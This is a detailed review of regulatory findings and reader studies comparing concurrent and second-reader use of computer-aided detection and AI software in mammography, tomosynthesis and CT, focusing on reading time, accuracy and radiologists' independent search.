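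iCAD also tested whether radiologists found more cancers with the software. The share they found rose from 82.3% to 84.5%, counting each cancer separately, but this could have been due to chance. The time saving was therefore the only benefit the study established. The published version of the study, as summarised by ARRS (2018), the American Roentgen Ray Society, put the improvement in reading time first in its title and the accuracy second. R2 had promoted ImageChecker for the cancers it would help radiologists find.

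### The FDA's reservations

iCAD had excluded 50 cases from the study because its reference radiologist disagreed with the hospital's assessment, and 18 of the 57 women with benign biopsies lacked the follow-up that the FDA wanted. The FDA said these problems would have prevented approval if iCAD had not done further analyses, which supported the original results.

The analysis also failed to link each radiologist's speed to their accuracy. In the FDA's words, there was "no penalty" for a faster reading that was wrong. Suppose half the radiologists read much faster and missed more cancers, while the other half kept their usual pace and found more. The software would pass because average reading time would fall and average accuracy would stay the same, even though patients of the faster radiologists would be worse off.

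The FDA also recognised that users might rely too heavily on the software when it found nothing, fail to examine the slices properly and miss cancers they would otherwise have found. It thought this risk was mitigated because the software was only an aid and the radiologist always made the final decision.

Leaving the final decision to the radiologist is a good safeguard against false detections, since a radiologist can look at an enhanced region and dismiss it. It does little about the risk that the FDA had just described, because a radiologist can't make an informed decision about a part of the breast they haven't looked at. The second-reader rule was meant to address that risk by protecting the radiologist's search.

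The FDA weighed this risk against the benefit of letting radiologists review more images. It did not refer the application to its advisory panel because it believed the panel had already reviewed substantially the same information. In 2008 the panel had recommended testing mammography software in both sequential and concurrent reading. iCAD compared concurrent use only with reading without software, so its study could not show whether radiologists would have done better if they had seen the software's output only after reading the images themselves.

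### Concurrent software for breast ultrasound

PowerLook was the first concurrent product for mammography, and a similar product for ultrasound appeared at about the same time. Automated ultrasound also produces stacks of images, and a radiologist has to review six stacks per examination, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD software speeds up ABUS interpretations*. Papaioannou, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the ultrasound product soon after the FDA approved it, in *Interpretation Time Using a Concurrent-Read Computer-Aided Detection System for Automated Breast Ultrasound*. The 18 radiologists in the study read faster with the software and about as accurately as without it.

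*Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* reports a similar reduction in reading time. Eight readers took an average of 158 seconds to read one breast in the usual way and 133 seconds with the software, about 16% less. Concurrent display seems to have become attractive because of the large number of images, whether from X-rays or ultrasound.

Concurrent CAD had a smaller benefit in a Korean study by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in which two experienced and two novice radiologists read 100 tomosynthesis examinations, 70 of them with cancer. It reduced reading time by 14% for both groups, as AuntMinnieEurope (2018) reported in *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%*.

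### Later products and their reader studies

The FDA cleared the second version of PowerLook, now better known as ProFound AI, on 6 December 2018. It uses deep learning, detects calcifications as well as soft-tissue lesions, and draws outlines on the slices. Clicking an outline takes the radiologist to the slice where the software found the lesion (Innolitics). Other companies followed with concurrent products.

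| Product | Readers | Cases (cancers) | Reading time without and with software | AUC without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFound AI | 24 | 260 (65) | 64.1 s → 30.4 s | 0.795 → 0.852 |
| Transpara 1.6 | 18 | 240 (65) | 41 s → 36 s | 0.833 → 0.863 |
| Genius AI Detection | 17 | 390 (106) | 46.3 s → 52.0 s | 0.794 → 0.825 |
| Lunit INSIGHT DBT | 15 | 258 (65) | 54.4 s → 48.5 s | 0.897 → 0.915 |

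The Transpara figures come from *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, by van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021). The Lunit reading times come from *Impact of AI for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis on Breast Cancer Detection*, and the Lunit AUC comes from the FDA summary on Innolitics. The studies used different cases, viewing software and timing methods, so a difference between two rows does not show that one product is better.

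All four products also improved accuracy, which the original PowerLook had not. With ProFound AI, sensitivity rose from 77.0% to 85.0% and specificity from 62.7% to 69.6%. Lunit's gain was smaller and only just statistically significant.

ProFound AI produced by far the largest time saving. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quoted Conant as saying that concurrent AI might bring reading times back to about those of a flat mammogram. But concurrent display does not always save time. Radiologists took 5.7 seconds longer with Hologic's Genius AI Detection and recalled 25.8% of cancer-free women instead of 23.4%, though their sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 75.9% (Innolitics).

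The time saved seems to depend on how radiologists move through the images. In the Transpara study, nine of the 18 radiologists had a synthetic 2D image with marks they could click to reach the right slice. Their average reading time fell by 19%, from 39 to 32 seconds. The other nine saw marks only within the stack and saved 4%. Some of that gap may come from the radiologists themselves, since the two groups were different people. Six of the 18 were slower with the software, one of them by 38%.

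The FDA cleared Genius even though it lengthened readings, because saving time was not a requirement. These products came under a regulation for software that both detects suspicious regions and assesses them, and Hologic argued that Genius met the regulation's requirement to improve detection and diagnosis. A product with the original PowerLook's results, which made radiologists faster but not demonstrably more accurate, might not have met it. Saving time became the main claim in 2017, but later manufacturers also had to show a benefit in accuracy.

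MammoScreen, made by the French company Therapixel, extended concurrent use to both types of mammogram. *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020) describes a study in which 14 radiologists read 240 flat mammograms with and without MammoScreen. In July 2025 the FDA cleared MammoScreen 4 as a "concurrent reading and reporting aid" for flat mammograms and tomosynthesis. Three reader studies, one of which included earlier examinations for comparison, found a higher AUC with the software (Innolitics). Hologic distributes Therapixel's software as Genius AI Detection PRO, which is a different product from Genius AI Detection.

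In November 2023, the FDA cleared Lunit INSIGHT DBT for concurrent use with tomosynthesis. Lunit already had a deep-learning product for flat mammograms, but it was labeled for use after physicians completed their initial reading. Both products outline suspicious regions and score them, so better algorithms alone can't explain the change in reading order. The number of images in tomosynthesis is probably part of the reason.

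### An unaided reading of part of the examination

ProFound AI keeps some of the second-reader sequence. In its study, radiologists read the 2D images first, then opened the slices with the outlines and scores already displayed. The FDA summary for Genius also gives this order for ProFound AI, but lists no such instruction for Genius. A radiologist who follows this order searches the 2D images independently, but not the slices.

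This gives less protection than a complete unaided reading. Conant and colleagues describe a woman with a 5 mm invasive cancer. Her 2D images showed nothing suspicious, and the cancer was visible in only one of the two tomosynthesis views. The software outlined it, and 22 of the 24 radiologists found it with the software, compared with 12 without. If the software had missed it, an unaided reading of the 2D images would not have revealed it, and only the radiologist's search of the slices could have found it.

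Judging by the reading times, this search was probably short. Radiologists took 30.4 seconds per examination with the software, including the 2D images. If they spent 17 to 25 seconds on those images, as readers did in the stopwatch study and the Oslo trial, they had only about 5 to 13 seconds left for all the slices, compared with about 39 to 47 seconds without the software. This comparison is rough because the readers and cases differed, but radiologists probably could not search four stacks as thoroughly in a quarter of the time.

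Radiologists still did better on average with the software. The software alone detected 59 of the 65 cancers in the study (91%), so overall sensitivity could have risen even if radiologists became considerably less likely to find the other six, as the break-even calculation for marked and unmarked cancers shows. The average over all 65 is therefore weak evidence about whether that happened.

### Where radiologists save the time

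Radiologists using concurrent software can save time by reaching a suspicious region sooner or by spending less time searching the rest of the breast. Reaching a suspicious region sooner probably does no harm, but it can't explain much of the saving on normal examinations, where there is no cancer to reach. On those examinations, the software might help the radiologist find and dismiss harmless regions more quickly. It might also reassure the radiologist that a thorough search is unnecessary.

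In the Transpara study, radiologists with the clickable image saved the most time, about 30%, on the examinations that the software scored lowest. For one cancer-free woman with the lowest possible score, 17 of the 18 radiologists read faster with the software, and the average time fell from 36 to 19 seconds. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that readers, although new to the software, were confident enough to spend less time on examinations it rated as probably normal.

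This is an efficient use of time if the scores are reliable. Since low scores are much more common in screening than in a study where a quarter of the women have cancer, van Winkel and colleagues estimate that the time saved in screening would be about 20%. But a cancer the software misses may receive a low score, and the radiologist would then spend less time on an examination that needed a careful independent search.

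The Oslo trial included cancers with spiky edges that one reader found on tomosynthesis and another missed. The readers who found them typically spent more than 200 seconds on the examination, while those who missed them spent about 60 to 70, close to the time for a normal examination. In 13 of 28 cases where the cancer was visible enough to act on, the reader who missed it took less time than the median for a normal examination. About half would have fallen below that median even at their normal pace, so there is little sign that they rushed. They probably took the examinations for normal ones, and software that speeds up the reading of normal examinations would shorten readings like these too.

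Scores may also mislead radiologists who take them literally. ProFound AI's scores are calculated as if half of all women had cancer. In such a group, a case score of 70% would mean a 70% probability of cancer. In screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 1.2%. According to the FDA summary, the scores are higher than the real probability of cancer and show only a relative level of concern. A radiologist who took 70% as the real probability would therefore recall too many women, while one who had learned to discount the scores might dismiss a correct warning.

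Conant and colleagues reported results for each radiologist, which partly addressed the FDA's concern that average results could conceal readers who had gone too fast. Fourteen of the 24 radiologists improved in sensitivity, specificity and speed. All three whose sensitivity fell had higher specificity and read faster. AUC fell slightly for two radiologists, by 0.014 and 0.004, and they had the fourth-largest and the largest time savings, at 66 and 90 seconds per examination. These falls in AUC were small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the FDA's concern.

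The readings in these studies had no consequences for patients, and Conant and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may behave differently in the clinic. They may be more careful when a patient's health is at stake, or rely more on the software once they are used to it and have many examinations to finish.

### New versions without new reader studies

Once a concurrent product is on the market, a manufacturer may be able to get a new version cleared without testing how radiologists read with it. For Genius AI Detection 2.0, Hologic compared how the software alone performed on images from its new Envision machine and on images from older machines (Innolitics). This comparison can show whether the software detects cancers equally well on both, but not whether radiologists search differently when they use it.

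Lunit took a similar approach with version 1.2 of INSIGHT DBT, which the FDA cleared for concurrent use on 26 March 2026. The main test ran the software on 3,277 examinations without readers. A second analysis compared the software alone with 15 unaided radiologists on 258 cases and found a higher AUC for the software (0.943 against 0.898). Neither measured how radiologists performed when using the new version (Innolitics).

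The new version lets radiologists choose one of three thresholds, and it can fill in a draft report based on its rating of the case. At the default threshold, the software had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 77.6%. At the highest, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 93.4%. Radiologists who choose the highest threshold will see far fewer false alarms, but the software will miss about twice as many cancers (18.5% instead of 8.9%). They would need to search more carefully on their own to make up for this, although they may have chosen that threshold to save time.

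## Studies that compare the two reading modes directly

Like the original PowerLook study, later tests of concurrent products compared them only with unaided reading, so they can't show which reading mode is better. To compare the modes, researchers have to give readers the same software and cases in both. Most such trials come from outside mammography, mainly from CT (computed tomography) scans of the colon and lungs. CT produces a large stack of slices, so searching a CT scan is more like searching a tomosynthesis exam than a flat mammogram.

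### Sequential and crossover designs

In a sequential design, a radiologist judges a case unaided, then immediately sees the software's output and judges the case again. The two judgements are minutes apart, so little changes between them except that the radiologist has seen the output. The M-Vu and AccuDetect studies used this design.

A crossover design spreads the readings over two sessions. In the first, the radiologist reads half the cases unaided and half with the software. In the second, at least four weeks later, the radiologist reads each case the other way. Fatigue in one session therefore affects both kinds of reading equally. But radiologists judge the same case differently from one month to the next, and the FDA guidance notes that this adds variation that a sequential design avoids. A crossover study therefore needs more readers or more cases than a sequential study to detect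 the same effect.

Gwise was concerned that a reader in the sequential design "may subconsciously want to compete with the CAD device", Medical Device Daily reported. If that makes the reader search more carefully than usual before seeing the software's marks, the software will seem to add less than it would in the clinic.

In its guidance, the FDA warns of the opposite bias, in which a reader holds back in the unaided reading and the software seems to add more than it does. It suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading, and telling the reader which ones only at that point. Readers then have to treat every unaided judgement as possibly their last. The second judgement also benefits from extra time with the images, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. The second look is a real benefit of second-reader use, but radiologists who open the marks immediately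 won't get it.

Radiologists who compete with the software search harder before they see its marks, which makes the software look less useful. In second-reader use, they keep whatever they find in that search, so the final result also improves. The extra effort therefore makes second-reader use look better than concurrent use when researchers compare the two modes. If radiologists search less hard after the trial, some of that advantage will disappear.

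### Why a comparison with unaided reading is not enough

In the MammoScreen study, 14 radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 65.8% to 69.1% with concurrent use, according to AuntMinnie's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography*. This 3.3-point gain is close to the 3.6-point gain in the sequential M-Vu study, but the two studies used different software, cases and readers, so the similarity doesn't show that the two modes work equally well. MammoScreen might have helped its readers more, or less, if they had seen its output only after an unaided reading.

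The eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues also did not include a condition in which radiologists completed their own search before using the software. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara (Hall, 2025). With the software, their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, while the share of the breast they looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5% (HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*). Radiologists who searched on their own first might have had the same gain in accuracy without looking at less of the breast.

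Several recent studies also mix features of the two modes, which makes "with AI" hard to interpret:

- In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and tomosynthesis unaided, then again four weeks later with AI. In the second session they also saw their own earlier ratings, which would have encouraged them to stick to their first opinion.
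- In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026), six radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then with software in the same sitting. The paper calls this concurrent use, although an unaided reading always came first.
- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers had instructions to look at the AI's marks before the original brain images. Beforehand, the researchers showed them five examples of correct marks to build up their trust.

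Each of these can show how readers responded to one procedure, but not whether a different order would have been better.

### Polyps on CT scans of the colon

Radiologists search CT scans of the colon for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *CT colonography* (2008), Taylor, Charman and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the HTA trial, had ten radiologists read 25 scans in both modes, six weeks apart. The scans contained 69 polyps. Concurrent reading was 2.9 minutes faster than second-reader reading.

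For polyps of 6 mm or more, the odds of detection were 1.5 times the unaided odds in second-reader use and 1.3 times in concurrent use. Radiologists who found half of these polyps unaided would find about 60% in second-reader use and 57% in concurrent use. The difference between the two modes could easily be due to chance. When smaller polyps were included, the odds of detection were about a quarter lower in concurrent use than in second-reader use, a difference just short of statistical significance. But the average AUC was slightly higher in concurrent use (0.88) than in second-reader use (0.86).

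The unaided results in this trial came from the first half of the second-reader session, so both biases in the sequential design could have affected them. In *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection when used as a second and concurrent reader*, Halligan, Mallett and colleagues (2011) avoided this with a separate unaided reading. Sixteen experienced radiologists read scans of 112 patients, half of whom had polyps, three times at least a month apart: once unaided, once with the software as second reader and once with it as concurrent reader. The researchers randomised the order of the modes.

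Second-reader use raised sensitivity for patients with polyps by 7.0 percentage points, and concurrent use raised it by 4.5. Specificity fell by 2.5 and 2.2 points respectively, so false alarms increased by about the same amount in both. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Interpretation*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed 102 of the patients, who together had all 132 polyps.

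| | Unaided | Concurrent use | Second-reader use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for patients with polyps | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Specificity | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |
| Polyps of 5 mm or less found | 15.3% | 20.1% | 21.1% |

The difference between the modes was mostly in the larger polyps, which are more important to find. Radiologists found on average three or four more of the 56 larger polyps when they used the software as a second reader than when they used it concurrently.

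The software alone detected 40 of the 56 polyps, according to AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*. The averages do not separate these marked polyps from the 16 unmarked ones, so they do not show which kind radiologists lost in concurrent use. If both modes helped equally with the marked polyps, radiologists must have done about 21 points worse on the unmarked ones in concurrent use. If they did equally well on the unmarked polyps in both modes, they must have done about 8.5 points worse on the marked ones, perhaps because they dismissed more correct marks. The losses could also be a mixture of both.

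The evidence that second-reader use was better than concurrent use is also weaker than it looks. For patients with polyps of 6 mm or more, the gain of 7.1 points with second-reader use was statistically significant, while the gain of 4.2 points with concurrent use was not. But the plausible range for concurrent use, from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 8.9, included 7.1.

Boone and colleagues combined sensitivity and specificity into a single net benefit. They assumed that a quarter of the people screened have polyps and, from a survey of patients and health professionals, that finding one more true case is worth six extra false alarms:

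net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/6) × (0.75/0.25)

With a point of specificity counted half as much as a point of sensitivity, the net benefit was 6.0 points for second-reader use and 3.2 for concurrent use. Only the second-reader benefit was clearly above zero.

Concurrent use did not save these experienced radiologists time. They took 8.7 minutes per case with it and 7.9 minutes unaided, perhaps because the software averaged 13.6 false marks per patient. Ten radiologists who were new to these scans were faster with concurrent use, taking 8.9 minutes instead of 11.2, and their sensitivity rose from 39.1% to 53.2%. Boone and colleagues suggest that these readers may have paid less attention to unmarked parts of the colon. But they always read unaided first, so practice could explain some of the improvement in both speed and sensitivity. None of the ten tried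 second-reader use.

Other results are more favourable to showing the marks early. Boone and colleagues cite a study of seven moderately experienced radiologists in which both modes helped, with concurrent use helping slightly more. They also cite research in which a first-reader method for colon scans was as effective as second-reader use and took less time.

### Nodules on CT scans of the lungs

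In *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection* (Beyer, Zierott and colleagues, 2007), four radiologists read 50 chest scans for lung nodules, small rounded spots of which a few turn out to be cancer. They used the software concurrently in the first session and as a second reader about 14 weeks later. The unaided results came from the first part of the later session, before they used the software.

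AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* describes a comparison of the two modes by Giovanni Foti and colleagues in Verona, using scans of 100 cancer patients with 258 nodules. Two qualified radiologists read the scans unaided and later with the software as second reader, while two residents used it concurrently. In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, by Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues (2013), three experienced radiologists and three residents read 50 scans in both modes.

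| | Unaided | Concurrent use | Second-reader use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, sensitivity for nodules above 4 mm | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Beyer and colleagues, time per scan | 294 s | 274 s | 337 s |
| Verona, average sensitivity | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Verona, time per scan | 135 s | 195 s | 330 s |
| Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, detection score | – | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, time per scan | – | 132 s | 210 s |

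In Beyer's trial, concurrent use took 20 seconds less than unaided reading, with no loss of sensitivity for these nodules. It took 63 seconds less than second-reader use, but the radiologists found seven fewer nodules in every 100. Some of that gap may be due to practice, because the concurrent session always came first. Practice between sessions can't explain the rise in sensitivity from 68% to 75% within the later session, but the second look may have helped regardless of the software's marks.

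In the Verona study, the difference between the readers was a bigger problem than practice. The residents' sensitivity with concurrent software was between the qualified radiologists' unaided and second-reader results, but no one tested the residents without software or with it as second reader. Although the software made four false marks per scan, the qualified radiologists reported fewer false positives after seeing its output.

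An earlier German comparison had only two readers, but each used both modes. One found 52% of the nodules in concurrent use and 57% with the software as a second opinion, and the other found 69% and 74%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Lung computer-aided detection makes further improvements*.

Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues found the best trade-off for concurrent use. It took 78 seconds (37%) less than second-reader use, and its detection score was only 0.02 lower. This score works like AUC but gives credit only when the reader points to the right place. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but a trial with six readers and 50 scans could easily miss a modest loss.

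The definition of concurrent use may affect such results. Kobe University researchers who presented a similar comparison in 2010 defined it as letting the radiologist view the output without restriction (AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010)). A radiologist in the concurrent group could therefore finish a complete search before looking at the marks. If some did, the two modes differed less in practice than their names suggest.

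A British trial shows how concurrent use can include a deliberate search. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance and reading time* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017), radiographers marked nodules on lung screening scans. The radiologist accepted or rejected each mark, then searched the scan for anything the radiographer had missed. Average sensitivity was 90.8% with this method and 77.5% when radiologists read alone, and the time per scan fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. False positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

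The marks came from trained people, and the trial had no second-reader arm, so it does not establish which order is better for software. The sensitivity figures may be too high, because a nodule that a radiographer marked and a radiologist accepted could count as correct without further proof. But the trial shows that radiologists can look at marks first and still save time when the procedure requires them to search the whole scan afterwards. During that search, they already know where the marks are and may be less alert elsewhere.

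*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes comparisons of the two modes for lung nodules as limited, with varied results. It reports that concurrent use is usually faster, with slightly poorer performance.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI

The CT trials measured detection and time, but not why readers accepted or rejected the software's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) looked at this more closely with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs, decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, and estimated how likely the finding was. They also said whether they would want a colleague's opinion.

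The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven participants saw this output from the start. The other eight had to record provisional answers before pressing a button to reveal it, and could then change their answers. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after provisional answers |
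|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that participants also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Second opinions wanted on findings participants reported but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images for which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Median time per image | 152 s | 139 s |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the majority opinion is most reliable.

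Participants who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. To check whether the flags caused this, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. The AI was about equally confident in both, but flagged only those above it. Participants who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered before seeing the output reported 40% and 25%. This smaller difference was probably due mostly to the images themselves, because these participants hardly changed their answers after seeing the flags.

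Those eight participants changed 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which by a rough calculation raised the share of flagged findings they reported from 61% to 65%. The group with immediate output reported 71%, so the AI's advice seems to have influenced that group more than twice as much, assuming that the two groups would have done equally well without it.

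Recording an answer first therefore made participants less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. They were two points less accurate than the group that saw the AI's answer first when the AI was right, and four points more accurate when it was wrong. With those differences, seeing the AI's answer first gives better overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time, so the average mostly reflected cases where its advice was good.

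That average counts missed abnormalities and false alarms equally. On the same findings, when the AI was right, the group with immediate output made fewer false alarms but missed slightly more abnormalities (11% against 8%). When the AI was wrong, that group missed 27%, against 25% in the other group. These differences are too small to be reliable with so few participants, but they mean the higher accuracy is not evidence of fewer misses.

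One point in favour of immediate output is that participants who saw the AI first were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. When they had reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% among participants who answered before seeing the AI. These figures are uncertain too, because some participants never asked for a second opinion. But they suggest that participants who saw the AI early treated disagreement as a reason to check, while those who had already answered tended to consider the case settled.

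Having to answer first did not measurably increase reading time, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Participants still felt that it slowed them down, rating the AI 2.5 on a seven-point scale for helping them work faster, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw its output from the start. Fogliato and colleagues think people avoid reopening a finished decision because it takes mental effort. They suggest keeping the immediate display but asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding.

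These results seem to conflict with the CT trials, where readers usually gained more from software they saw second. The type of output may explain the difference. A mark on a CT scan can point to a nodule the reader never noticed, so the reader can accept it without admitting a mistake in judgement. The veterinary radiologists had already answered a question about every finding, so the AI could help only if they changed their answers. Software used as a second reader may therefore work better for search errors than for decision errors.

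### From CT and dog X-rays to screening mammography

The time saved by concurrent use is the result most likely to hold in other settings, because only second-reader use includes a complete unaided reading. The saving matters more for tomosynthesis than for two-dimensional mammograms, which are quicker to read. In Verona, second-reader use added more than three minutes to the reading of each scan.

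Differences in sensitivity are harder to transfer from the CT trials to mammography screening. In Halligan's trial, half of the patients had polyps, whereas about six in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. Readers who realise that abnormalities are common may read differently, which the FDA guidance calls context bias. Radiologists who expect to find something in every second case have good reason to search the unmarked areas. In screening, they might search hundreds of unmarked examinations without finding a cancer, so they may be more tempted to stop early. Concurrent use could then cause more misses in screening than the CT trials suggest. However, AuntMinnie's account of Halligan's trial mentions earlier mammography research in which CAD seemed to work better when abnormalities were rare.

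The tasks in these studies also differ from reading screening mammograms. The 50 scans that Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues used contained 207 nodules, so a reader who had found one could expect to find more. Missing one of several nodules may not change what happens to the patient. Most women with a screen-detected cancer have only one, and if the radiologist misses it, it will probably go undiagnosed until it causes symptoms or until the next screening round. Fogliato's participants had a checklist of findings, which a radiologist searching a mammogram does not have, and they worked from one image without the animal's history.

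Newer software could make concurrent use safer than it was in the colon trial, where 29% of the larger polyps were unmarked. ProFound AI left only 9% of the cancers in its study unmarked. If radiologists' sensitivity were 21 points lower for unmarked cancers, overall sensitivity would fall by about 2 points with 9% unmarked, compared with about 6 points with 29% unmarked. But radiologists may trust better software more, which could lead them to miss a larger share of the cancers it doesn't mark.

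Researchers who run trials of second-reader use can also make sure that radiologists first read the images unaided, as Fogliato and colleagues did. An advantage that depends on a complete first search will be smaller wherever radiologists are free to skip that search. Most of the radiologists Zheng and colleagues observed skipped it for microcalcifications.

A mammography trial could test the effect on independent search by having the same radiologists read unaided, concurrently and with the software as second reader, and reporting results separately for cancers the software did not mark. With software that misses 9% of cancers, however, researchers would need about 650 cancers to obtain 60 unmarked ones, ten times as many as most of the tomosynthesis studies included. They could instead select cancers that the software had missed, but the FDA guidance advises manufacturers against choosing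 cases by how the software performs on them. That advice helps keep a product's average results unbiased, but it also means that manufacturers' studies will usually contain too few unmarked cancers to show in which mode radiologists miss fewer of them.

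## When deep-learning products show their output

Deep-learning software produces several kinds of output, and a screening programme can show each kind at a different time. For example, radiologists might see a score for the whole examination before they open the images, but no marks until they have finished reading. How much they search independently depends on what they know before they start, and on whether they must commit to a decision before they see the rest of the output.

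### Everything on display from the start

MammoScreen 4 can give the radiologist a lot of information at the outset. According to the FDA documents on Innolitics, it marks suspicious findings and classes each one as calcifications, a distortion, or a mass or asymmetry. It scores each finding, each breast and the whole examination, and gives each finding's position, including its depth and distance from the nipple. The practice's reporting system can turn these results into a draft report.

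A radiologist can open the images with this output in view, check the marked places and edit the draft. This involves no interruptions and is probably the quickest way to work. The label describes the output as complementary information, so the radiologist still has to search the rest of both breasts, but no later step depends on that search. A draft report may add to the temptation to stop searching early, because it already contains the software's findings, while the radiologist has to notice an unmarked cancer and add it.

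### Scores first and marks last in the Swedish trial

The first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening used a stricter order. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), more than 105,000 women at four Swedish sites had either ordinary double reading or a reading supported by Transpara 1.7. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, describe how radiologists worked in the AI group:

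1. The radiologist sees the examination's risk score in the worklist and on the image monitor. About a tenth of examinations have each score from 1 to 10, and the riskiest 1% carry an extra label.
2. The radiologist reads the images without marks.
3. At the end of the reading, the radiologist turns on the marks, which also have scores. Only examinations with a risk score of 8 or more, about 30% of the total, can have marks.
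4. The radiologist recalls the woman, clears her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. In the riskiest 1%, the instruction is to recall unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
5. If the risk score is 10, a second radiologist also reads the examination and can see the first one's assessment.

According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the manufacturer intends this version of Transpara as a concurrent reading aid. MASAI used the scores concurrently but kept the marks for second-reader use, instructing radiologists to display them only after their own search. Because the radiologists controlled when the marks appeared, this order again depended on them following the instruction.

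Without marks, radiologists chose where to look, but the score could still affect how carefully they searched. The risk of a less careful search was greatest for examinations with scores of 1 to 7, because radiologists knew before they started that the software rated the examination as low risk, that no marks would follow, and that no second radiologist would read it. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. In MASAI, only one radiologist would have searched for the other 10% to 13%.

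Despite this, screening detected more cancers in the AI group. Hernström and colleagues report 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group. Radiologists recalled 2.1% of women in the AI group and 1.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The latest results cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is about 82 cancers against 93. The trial's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, so the AI group's rate, which was 12% lower, was well within it. The difference was too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while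 specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

If low scores had made radiologists much less careful, interval cancers should have increased, but they did not. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement was safe on average, though a gain among high-scoring examinations could still hide a loss among low-scoring ones. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. A few extra misses among low-scoring examinations would also widen the gap between the two figures. Breaking down interval cancers by risk score would help to separate these explanations.

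MASAI can't show whether hiding the marks made a difference, because it compared AI support with double reading and no group of radiologists saw the marks from the start.

### Marks on request

Another way to protect the radiologist's independent search is to show output about a region only after the radiologist has selected it. Samulski and colleagues tested this with an older CAD product in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010). Readers clicked on a region they were inspecting, and if the software had marked it, they saw an outline and a malignancy score, coloured from yellow to red. They could not display all the marks at once.

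The nine readers were four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms. They read 120 film mammograms from Dutch screening, including 40 with a cancer that the original readers had missed. The researchers measured sensitivity at false-positive rates of up to 10%, which is one reason the figures are so low.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD on request | Time without CAD | Time with CAD on request |
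|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 70.0 s | 72.8 s |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 97.0 s | 96.7 s |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 84.7 s | 85.9 s |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with CAD. Since no marks drew readers to places they had overlooked, the gain must have come from better decisions about places they had already examined. Samulski and colleagues note that ordinary prompts produced no significant improvement in an earlier experiment with similar cases, when readers had little training.

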